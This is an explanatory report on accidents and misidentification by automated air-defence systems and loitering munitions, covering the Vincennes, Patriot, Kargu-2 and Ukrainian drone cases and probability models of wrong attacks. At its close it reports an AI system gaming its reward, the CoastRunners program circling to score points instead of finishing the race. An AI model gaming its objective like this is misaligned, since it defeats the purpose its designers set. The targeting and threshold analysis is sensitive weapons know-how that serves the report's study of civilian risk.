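The rules of engagement did not require US commanders to wait to be shot at before firing. A less censored copy of the US Department of Defense report adds that the force's internal guidance told crews to label "all" tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was a suspect before anyone made a mistake about it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the ship would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, said he would have the guidance corrected.

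The ship broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one. The inquiry also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight nearly collided with another airliner after following a US warship's instruction to turn.

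The crews had little recent practice in deciding whether a suspicious track was an airliner. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges. Of these, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Commercial traffic was heavy, though, with at least 1,775 flights passing through the area controlled from Oman in a single week that July.

#### The captain's decision

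Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor. He had announced that he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about ten miles away.

An officer stood up and said, correctly, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, but he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

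The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Aegis worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. That conclusion is fair about the radar, but it understates the flaws in the display design. The large screens that Rogers used could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current height. To learn that the airliner was climbing, he needed a small readout on a console or a report from someone who had read one correctly. Crowe recommended better displays, with the most important data on the large screen.

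Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal and issued the air-defence adviser a letter of censure. Crowe doubted that any single piece of information would have been decisive, and the defence secretary withdrew the letter on his recommendation. The findings about the radar data are strong because they contradict the Navy's own crew. The judgement that Iran bore the main responsibility deserves more caution, since it came from Crowe, the most senior officer in the armed forces that had fired the missiles.

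### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes made a mistake even though the computer's record was correct. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot computer itself misclassified a friendly aircraft, and the crew accepted the result.

#### The British Tornado

On 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery near the border classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars by homing in on their emissions. The battery fired and killed both airmen.

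Patriot had analysed the track's speed, range, height and angle of descent. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the pre-programmed criteria were very broad and covered missiles from around the world. A jet descending quickly towards an airfield near the battery could meet them. Criteria limited to the missiles Iraq was known to have might have excluded the Tornado, though they could also have missed a weapon nobody knew about.

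The battery interrogated the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system but received no valid reply. According to FlightGlobal (2004), investigators suspected that the IFF equipment had lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working. The airmen therefore had no reason to take extra care, and the missing reply gave the battery's crew another reason to believe that the aircraft was a missile.

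The self-defence rules allowed the crew to engage a track that met the criteria. A minister told the UK Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and IFF procedures among the contributory factors.

It also names "autonomous" operation by the battery. Unlike in debates about autonomous weapons, the word here means that the battery was working without its normal links to other units. It lacked them because part of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal reported.

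Published accounts describe the timing differently. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the false classification and the aircraft's destruction. A press report in the AI Incident Database says the Tornado was about one minute's flying time from the battery when the missile struck. These are different periods, so both figures could be roughly right. If the battery crew had even one spare minute, a working link to a headquarters that knew about the returning aircraft might have been enough to save it.

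#### The Navy F/A-18 and a third error

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crews had again mistaken a jet for an incoming missile. Less of the official evidence on this case is public, so it is harder to tell how far the crews could have checked the computer's classification before they fired.

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a US Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter. The fighter's pilot bombed the system's radar in response, and nobody in the aircraft died.

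CNA uses the shootdown of White's aircraft as an example of fallible human judgement, whereas the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, put more weight on the machine. The board's full report is classified. According to SpaceNews, the public summary found that:

- Patriot had too much autonomy, and troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets;
- systems for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones performed poorly;
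- the force could not combine data from the Patriot radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield.

The board said the deficiency was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

The board also called Patriot a "substantial success", because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Including the two friendly aircraft, 18 per cent of the 11 objects it destroyed were friendly. As with image detectors, even a very low error rate can produce a share this high when non-targets are common. For example, a system that wrongly shoots down one in 10,000 friendly flights within range will destroy about two if 20,000 pass.

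Giving humans a larger role has the same limits here as in the review of target lists. Rogers had full control of his missiles, but he relied on false reports even though nearby consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude. The crew that fired on the Tornado needed outside information, such as the flight plans of returning aircraft, because their screen showed it as a missile.

Crews still make such mistakes with modern equipment. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived.

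### The gun accident in South Africa

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded others during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, a type that can aim and fire under computer control. It swung away from its intended direction of fire and shot soldiers at neighbouring guns.

Early press reports raised the possibility of a software error, and writers on autonomous weapons have often repeated it. South African officials later blamed a mechanical fault. The public evidence does not establish that the gun selected a target or that its software caused the burst. The accident is weak evidence about errors in automatic targeting, but it shows how quickly an automatic gun pointing the wrong way can kill people, and even a person with a hand on the switch may need a second or more to react.

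### Why complex systems have accidents nobody foresaw

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such accidents are bound to happen from time to time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the operators can't see. UNIDIR, which applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, describes tightly coupled parts as having no slack between them, so that a fault in one directly affects the next.

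The loss of the Tornado fits this description. The jet's transponder failed without alerting the aircrew, and a shipment of communications equipment was late. The missile criteria were broad, the pilot descended quickly, and the rules let an isolated battery defend itself. Many flights could have survived any one of these conditions, but together they made a friendly jet look like a missile to a battery crew that had little time and could not check with anyone else.

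Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they add parts that can also fail. IFF is meant to protect friendly aircraft, but its failure that night contributed to one being shot down. UNIDIR points out that the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, two US space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig all suffered disasters despite careful planning and several layers of protection. More automation can also increase the workload of the people who supervise it, because they must work out what the system is doing before they can intervene.

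Perrow's theory explains why accidents recur but does not predict how often, and almost any disaster looks like an unlucky combination of events afterwards. The theory can also make a known weakness seem unavoidable. The Defense Science Board said the identification problem behind the Tornado's loss was no surprise. The Army could have worked on that problem even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events that killed the crew.

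### How some organisations keep accidents rare

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. On US aircraft carriers, where jets land on a crowded, moving deck, they found that crews trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing if something looked wrong. Later work on these *high-reliability organisations* also stressed reporting small errors before they combined into large ones.

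The crew of the Vincennes lacked some of these habits at the critical moment. One officer suggested that the aircraft was commercial, but nobody stopped to settle the question. The adviser repeated a report he could have checked at a glance. A less experienced officer who had not completed his formal qualification had taken over the post that normally provided a second check. The captain of the Sides kept a correct judgement to himself because he trusted the more advanced Vincennes.

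Yet the Navy had given the Vincennes its highest readiness ratings. The ship had trained against aircraft, missiles and fast boats, but because it deployed early, it missed two exercises designed for the Middle East. It had never been in combat before that day.

High reliability is harder to achieve in air defence than on a carrier deck. Deck crews can practise the real task many times a day and see at once whether a landing succeeded. Missile crews almost never fire at a real attacker, and simulated attackers may behave more predictably than real ones. An enemy can also study a crew's procedures and exploit them. Good habits can make a mistaken shootdown less likely, but years without one may only mean that the crew has not yet faced a difficult case.

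### One error repeated across many units

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, argued that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on both how often it fails and how much damage it can do before people regain control. Human crews differ in experience and temperament, so one may reject a track that another accepts, whereas identical weapons with the same software can make the same error whenever they meet the same conditions.

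Suppose a software fault causes an air-defence unit in automatic mode to attack a wrong target every 30 seconds, and people need two minutes to stop it. One unit would make four mistaken attacks, and 20 identical units with the same fault at the same time would make 80.

The multiplication holds only if all 20 units meet the condition that triggers the fault. A broken transponder on one aircraft affects only the batteries within range, but a faulty update or a new kind of signal across a whole front could affect every unit. Human approval would reduce the total if the crews judged independently. If they rejected half the false targets, 40 wrong engagements would remain. Crews with automation bias, who have learnt to trust the software, would reject fewer.

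Human forces can repeat an error too. The instruction to treat every track from Iran as a presumed enemy applied across the US force in the Gulf, not just on the Vincennes. Shared software is easier to correct, because engineers can send a fix to all 20 units at once, while commanders would have to retrain 20 crews. But engineers can send the fix only after somebody has recognised the fault.

The Patriot incidents partly support Scharre's argument. One type of system misidentified three friendly aircraft in less than two weeks. However, these were separate incidents, not a simultaneous failure across many batteries, and the published evidence does not show that one software fault caused all three.

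Two minutes may also be too optimistic. An operator has no reason to intervene until she realises that the targets are wrong, and shooting down the wrong aircraft may look just like a successful defence on her screen. About 25 minutes after the Vincennes fired, its crew reported that they had shot down an F-14. A message from the ship's regional headquarters that mentioned the overdue airliner came almost eight hours after the missiles struck. If an automatic unit made one wrong engagement every 30 seconds for 25 minutes, it would make 50, and 20 units would make 1,000, though they would probably run out of missiles or targets first.

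## Weapons that search for their own targets

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that flies over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it and explodes. An air-defence battery, by contrast, waits for aircraft to come within range. A loitering munition is an autonomous weapon if it chooses the target by itself.

Such weapons have existed for decades. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, reprints a description of the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. Crews often switch their radars off to hide, so the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours until one comes back on.

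### From launch to impact

Newer munitions use cameras and can therefore search for objects that emit nothing, such as lorries. A typical flight has five steps:

1. People load a map, a search area and a *target profile*, the Red Cross's term for a generalised description of a type of target.
2. The drone flies to the area. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, some drones find their way by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain.
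3. The drone sweeps the area, and its sensor covers a strip of ground. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide covers 20 square kilometres in an hour.
4. Software compares each object with the profile and either rejects it or reports a target. With a camera, this depends on a detection threshold, as in software that labels drone film.
5. A reported target triggers the attack. If the software reports none, the flight ends without one.

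In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software matches images with examples but does not understand the situation the way an operator does.

### Finishing an attack or choosing a target

Many drones described as AI-guided only finish an attack that a person began. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes this function, called "target lock". The operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it, and software then keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone keeps flying towards the target.

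VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Borysivka on a warehouse where a Russian drone crew seemed to be hiding. Two pilots had tried to hit it, but jamming brought their drones down. A third pilot used a Bumblebee, a small drone with target lock. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the drone's picture with a digital map, and the pilot handed control to the software. The drone lost all contact near the ground but still hit the outer wall.

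| | Who picks the object | What the software does | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot | Little | The attack usually fails |
| Target lock | The pilot | Tracks the marked object and steers to it | The attack continues |
| Area search | The software, from a profile | Searches, selects and attacks | The attack continues, and no person has seen the target |

A drone with target lock is only semi-autonomous, but it can still kill the wrong people if the pilot misidentifies the target or the tracker switches from one lorry to another as they pass. But a person saw the object shortly before impact, whereas a weapon that searches an area for its own target may strike hours after anyone last looked there.

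### What changes after launch

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a rocket launcher on a farm track at noon, with no civilians in sight. Relying on this footage, a commander sends a munition to search the surrounding fields. By the time it arrives, the launcher may have driven away and farm workers may be going home in lorries, some loaded with irrigation pipes.

Information about a target's location goes out of date faster if the target moves often. If launchers stay in one place for an hour on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the chance that a launcher is still where it was last seen is 61 per cent after half an hour and 14 per cent after two hours.

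With a working radio link, an operator could see the change and cancel the attack. Designers have to decide what the drone does if it loses the link. If it abandons the attack, the enemy can defeat it by jamming. If it continues, the operator can no longer cancel the attack, and jamming is most likely where the fighting is heaviest.

The drone may also search the wrong place. An expert told UNN that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians. A navigation error of 1 per cent of that distance would shift the search area by two kilometres, perhaps from empty fields to a village.

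### The chance of a wrong attack

Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the probabilities for such weapons more than 20 years ago. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, derived a formula for the chance that a munition searches an area without attacking a false target. In slightly different notation, it needs three numbers:

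- *d*, the density of civilian objects that resemble the target;
- *q*, the probability that the munition wrongly attacks such an object when it sees one;
- *A*, the area it searches.

On average, the munition scans *dA* such objects, and *dqA* of them would trigger an attack. If the objects are scattered at random, the chance that none triggers an attack is exp(−*dqA*), so the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − exp(−*dqA*) if the munition finds no real target first.

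Suppose there are 5 lorries per square kilometre, the munition mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers, and it searches 20 square kilometres. It scans 100 lorries on average, so *dqA* is 1 and the chance that it attacks at least one is about 63 per cent, even though it classifies 99 per cent of lorries correctly. Direct multiplication gives almost the same answer, because the chance of scanning exactly 100 lorries without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

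The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **The lorries are scattered independently, with the same average density everywhere.** Real lorries gather on roads and in car parks, so the risk is much higher on some routes than on others.
- **The munition sees each lorry once, and *q* does not change.** Dust, a low sun or a new type of load could raise it during the flight.
- **The munition attacks the first object it accepts.** It has only one warhead, so it can make at most one wrong attack. A reusable drone with many weapons could make more.
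- **The density is right for the time of the search.** A count of lorries made at night may be far too low for the afternoon.

### When a real target is in the area

A munition that finds and attacks the launcher first can no longer hit a lorry. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates how much this reduces the chance of a wrong attack. Let *p* be the probability that the munition recognises a real target when it sees one, and let *x* = *dqA*. If the area contains exactly one target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, the munition attacks that target with probability *p*(1 − exp(−*x*))/*x*. It attacks nothing with probability (1 − *p*)exp(−*x*), and the remainder is the probability of a wrong attack.

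With *p* at 80 per cent and the same lorries as before, their formulas give these results:

| Real targets in the 20 km² | Attacks a real target | Attacks a civilian lorry | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| One | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Ten on average, scattered at random | 89% | 11% | Under 1% |

The same weapon with the same error rate is about six times as likely to hit a civilian lorry in an area with no targets as in one with about ten. Old information is therefore dangerous even if the number of civilians stays the same. In the example of the launcher that stays for an hour on average, a search that begins after half an hour has a 31 per cent chance of hitting the launcher and a 50 per cent chance of hitting a lorry. After two hours the figures are 7 and 60 per cent. (This assumes that a launcher still present at the start stays until the search ends.)

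The engineers mainly wanted weapons that hit their targets. Jacques reports that, in earlier analyses, the rate of false attacks, *dq*, was the most critical factor in whether a search munition succeeds. For a single target in 50 square kilometres, the chance of success begins to fall rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre. The rate in the lorry example is five times that threshold.

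A force can also lower its rate of false attacks while losing few correct ones. In a worked case by Kish and colleagues with 25 false targets on average, the threshold that gave the most correct attacks produced one 53.5 per cent of the time and a wrong attack 31.8 per cent of the time. When they capped wrong attacks at 20 per cent, correct attacks fell only to 48.3 per cent.

Without such a cap, the best threshold falls steadily during the flight, because the calculation gives no value to an unused munition. Near the end, the munition attacks anything it meets, which Kish and colleagues call a "go for broke" tactic. For the two scenarios with an even mix of targets and false targets, this approach raised the chance of hitting a real target by less than 4 per cent compared with a fixed threshold. The result is theoretical and does not describe a weapon in service, but it illustrates what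 can happen if developers reward software only for hits.

### Why limits on area, time and target type help

A commander can reduce *dqA* by making any of its three factors smaller. Where there are no real targets, cutting the search area from 20 square kilometres to 5 reduces the chance of hitting a lorry from 63 to 22 per cent, and cutting it to 1 square kilometre reduces the chance to 5 per cent.

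A smaller area could also leave out the target, but this costs little if the force has a good idea of where the target is. Suppose a report places a launcher at a certain point, with an 86 per cent chance that it is within one kilometre. The munition starts at that point and spirals outwards. With the earlier values for *d*, *q* and *p*, the formulas of Kish and colleagues give:

| Search radius | Attacks the launcher | Attacks a lorry | Attacks a lorry if the launcher has left |
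|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km | 74% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 km | 66% | 8% | 15% |

The outer ring contains 84 per cent of both the ground and the lorries, but adds only eight percentage points to the chance of success. Kish and colleagues found the same pattern in a more extreme case, where the best solution was to switch off the sensor beyond a certain distance.

A time limit reduces the area a drone searches, which equals the width of the strip it scans multiplied by its speed and the search time, so halving the time halves the area. A time limit also leaves less time for the target to drive away and for civilians to arrive. For this purpose, the time has to be counted from when a person last saw the place, not from when the drone begins its search.

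Limiting the type of target reduces both *d* and *q*. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so a munition such as the Harpy encounters far fewer objects that it could mistake for a target. If 20 square kilometres contained one such object instead of 100 lorries, the chance of a wrong attack would drop from 63 to 1 per cent. The surroundings also matter. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from one looking for a command van near a motorway junction.

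If a weapon's target profile is "person", nearly every civilian outdoors matches it. Suppose an area has 50 people per square kilometre, all of them civilians, and the weapon has a 90 per cent chance of attacking each person it sees. Searching just a tenth of a square kilometre then gives it a 99 per cent chance of attacking at least one of them. Limiting the search to any practical area would therefore not make the weapon safe to use near a town.

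Wrong attacks also increase with the number of munitions. If ten munitions each searched a separate area like the first one, and none of the areas contained a real target, they would make about six wrong attacks on average.

A second munition could instead check the first one's choice, and they would attack only if both agreed. If each wrongly accepts 10 per cent of civilian objects and their errors are independent, both accept 1 per cent. But if one munition mistakes a lorry for a target, the next tends to make the same mistake. In an example by Jacques with the same average error, the second munition repeats the first one's mistake 14.5 per cent of the time, so both accept about 1.5 per cent, still a large improvement over a single munition. Their errors would be less alike if the munitions approached from different directions.

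In 2021 the Red Cross observed that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for limited periods, where no civilians were present and under close supervision. But it also saw interest in using them in cities, over larger areas, for longer periods and with less supervision.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a report that many newspapers took as the first evidence that an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The report described an offensive in Libya a year earlier, in which the UN-backed government's forces drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives into its target. The panel wrote that these systems had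 been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

The panel's text leaves the main questions open:

- **Did a Kargu-2 choose its own targets?** The panel described how operators had programmed the weapons, which is not the same as showing that they attacked without a link. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that it does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.
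- **Which weapon caused the losses?** The panel joined piloted drones and autonomous weapons with the word "or". The government's forces also used howitzers and rockets.
- **Did the software make a mistake?** The passage concerns convoys and retreating fighters. It identifies no civilian whom a Kargu-2 hit in error.

The evidence behind the passage was also thin. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the experts worked largely from a distance, using testimony and social media. Without a record of the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how they could have established that no operator was in control.

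Turkey denied the claim. Military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones had flown to the target areas by themselves and that operators had then decided whether to strike (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, insisted that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir rejected the claim but said autonomous attack was technically possible.

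These denials come from interested parties, so they do not settle the matter either. In the press article that Rešlová reprints, the weapons researcher Zachary Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it attacks autonomously or under manual control. Witnesses could not have told the difference. The Libyan case is fair evidence that armed forces had access to such a weapon in 2020, but it does not show how often the weapon errs.

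### Autonomous guidance in the war in Ukraine

Jamming has made autonomy much more valuable in Ukraine. Target lock has become common there, and the Bumblebee alone had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to its manufacturer. VTC News reported in January 2026 that piloted drones were still more numerous and caused most of the casualties.

Accounts differ on how far either side has gone beyond target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that people were still heavily involved in operating all deployed systems, especially in choosing the target. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said Ukraine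 had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Both men could be right if such attacks are rare.

Russia has used a self-targeting drone called the V2U since February 2025. It navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin inside, a small computer from the US company Nvidia with prices starting at about $249. Export controls on advanced AI chips do not cover it. In May 2026 Russia apparently began testing similar guidance on the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced drone.

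#### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the drone's final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and reports in many other outlets all relied on the same investigation.

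Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out an object it had learnt to recognise, most likely a propane tank. On the way, it failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The recovered hardware is the best evidence that the drones were autonomous. They had no antennas for remote control, and the group emitted no radio traffic. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that this would not be enough by itself, because a drone on a pre-programmed route needs no antenna either. But the computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code, which listed the types of object the drones were trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own.

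Most of the analysis comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a stake in how the world sees Russian weapons. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was more careful than the headlines, saying that, if confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-targeting AI. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) called the drone "fully autonomous", although people chose the petrol station.

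#### Deliberate attack or machine error?

People trained the drones' software to find propane tanks and sent the drones to a place that had them, so the deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not show that the software mistook a civilian object for a military one. Local authorities told reporters that petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks were among the drones' intended targets. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though it can become a military objective if an army refuels there. If the Russian planners had no such military reason, they deliberately attacked a civilian object, and a better detector would only have helped them hit it.

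The machine's error was flying into the wall, which changed where the warhead exploded and probably who died. A successful strike on propane tanks in a city might have killed more people. Limiting the search area would not have helped either, because the operators had already narrowed it to one petrol station.

The list of target types in a recovered drone can help investigators tell unintended strikes on civilians from attacks without military purpose. If the list contains only "military truck" and the drone hits a bus, the software has probably made a mistake. If it contains "propane tank" and the drone dives at one, the software has worked as intended. A drone that attacks any "person" it sees may kill a farmer without misrecognizing anything, because the people who chose that label did not distinguish farmers from soldiers. A pilot who follows a civilian on video and kills him has acted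 deliberately, whatever software the drone carries.

Few cases will leave such clear evidence. Most drones of this kind destroy themselves, and encryption would have hidden the code. The lack of other documented civilian deaths is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

Zaporizhzhia has since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition, along with about 240 miles of anti-drone netting across its defences. The sheeting may protect a petrol station, but a drone that doesn't recognise the tanks may, if its program allows, keep searching in a city with many objects that resemble them.

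## Attacks that serve no military purpose

The plastic sheeting around the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia should stop a drone from recognising its target. Armies also build decoys so that the enemy wastes weapons on them. Other attacks without military purpose may happen because a force pursues a high count of hits instead of the result the count was meant to measure, because its software follows instructions in a way nobody wanted, or because its automatic systems start fighting another state's systems before any commander has decided to fight.

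### Decoys and false signals

Suppose an army has 10 rocket launchers and places 30 wooden decoys among them. The attacker has 20 missiles and a detector that identifies 90 per cent of the real launchers and 60 per cent of the decoys as launchers. It therefore flags 9 launchers and 18 decoys. If the attacker fires one missile at each of 20 objects chosen at random from these 27, about 13 missiles hit decoys. The same arithmetic applies to false alerts about civilian lorries, except that here the enemy decides how many non-targets there are.

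A decoy that fools one detector will probably fool every weapon with the same software, and an enemy that captures such a weapon can test its decoys on it. UNIDIR lists "behavioural hacking" among the things adversaries can do to an autonomous weapon, which presumably means exploiting the way the weapon reacts.

In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of the US HIMARS rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed the positions to ships. A Ukrainian official said the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles. That number comes from the side that built the decoys, but an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Russian staff may have counted copies as real launchers, or exaggerated.

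Forces may fire on a false signal even if no enemy sent it. On the night of 4 August 1964, two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired hundreds of shells at radar contacts that their crews took for North Vietnamese torpedo boats. Such boats had attacked one of the ships two days earlier. The commander on the scene soon warned that freak weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, but President Lyndon Johnson still ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in response. Historians now generally agree that no boats were there. The Patriot crews of 2003 also fired at missiles that did not exist, though their radar was tracking real aircraft.

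### Counts that replace the goal

A commander can't see directly whether a campaign is weakening the enemy, so staff count things that are easier to see, such as targets struck or soldiers killed. Once promotions or supplies depend on the count, units have a reason to choose attacks that raise it, even if those attacks don't weaken the enemy. A measure becomes unreliable when people treat it as a goal, which economists call Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

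The US Army's "body count" in Vietnam is the best-known military example. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Weapons lost in canals or carried away could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The division's commanders had pressed units for high counts. An internal Army inquiry later estimated between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties.

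Software makes it easier to increase the number of targets. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said that on days when staff were short of targets, they lowered its cutoff for marking someone as a target.

#### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukrainian units earn points for strikes, and since August 2025 they have been able to exchange these points for drones and other equipment on an online marketplace called Brave1 Market. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that troops upload videos of their strikes to the army's Delta software and specialists check them. *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that about 95 per cent of drone units had joined the system by April 2026.

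The reward is large. The National Guard has collected 1.7 million points worth $195 million, or about $115 a point, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026).

With invented point values and chances of success, a crew's choice might look like this:

| Target | Points for a hit | Chance of a hit | Expected points per drone |
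|---|---|---|---|
| An abandoned, damaged vehicle nearby | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| A moving supply lorry far behind the front | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| The same lorry, with points multiplied by 2.5 for range | 75 | 30% | 22.5 |

In the first two rows, the crew earns twice as much by attacking the wreck, although losing the lorry would hurt the enemy far more. The third row illustrates the Defence Ministry's argument for the scheme, that well-chosen points direct effort to what matters. The ministry planned a multiplier for range to cut off Russian supplies and destroy drone crews in 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026). *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that in December the ministry set the reward for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone at five times that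 for a slower, piston-engined one.

Units earn points for reconnaissance, supply and evacuation missions as well as strikes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine orders over 500,000 drones for combat points via Brave1 Market*. UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated* reports that the scheme gives extra points for new methods. The ministry says the scheme supplements central supply rather than replacing it.

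Video checks make these counts much harder to invent than the body counts in Vietnam. They can confirm that a drone hit something, but not that the hit had military value. Averre notes that a recorded hit may not have destroyed its target. Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, which could reflect better aim, more drones or easier targets. The ministry reported about 820,000 hits for 2025, but its published breakdown into soldiers, vehicles and drones covers only 363,000 of them.

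A Ukrainian soldier told the BBC in July 2025 that some units deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled, to earn more points. One soldier's complaint doesn't show how common this is, and neither do the ministry's totals, because such a hit would count as a success if it passed the video check.

The scheme may also affect future software. *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) reports that the strike videos help to train AI models. Crews have little reason to submit film of mistaken attacks, so the training data could contain many rewarded hits and few errors. Engineers would have to get examples of mistaken attacks from other sources.

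### Programs that follow the letter of their instructions

Machine learning can cause the same problem even when no person is seeking a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries many actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula scores the results. Training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. UNIDIR cites a definition of machine-learning accidents that includes those caused when designers "specify the wrong objective function", meaning the wrong scoring formula.

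OpenAI published a harmless example in 2016. It had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting objects along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three objects repeatedly. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

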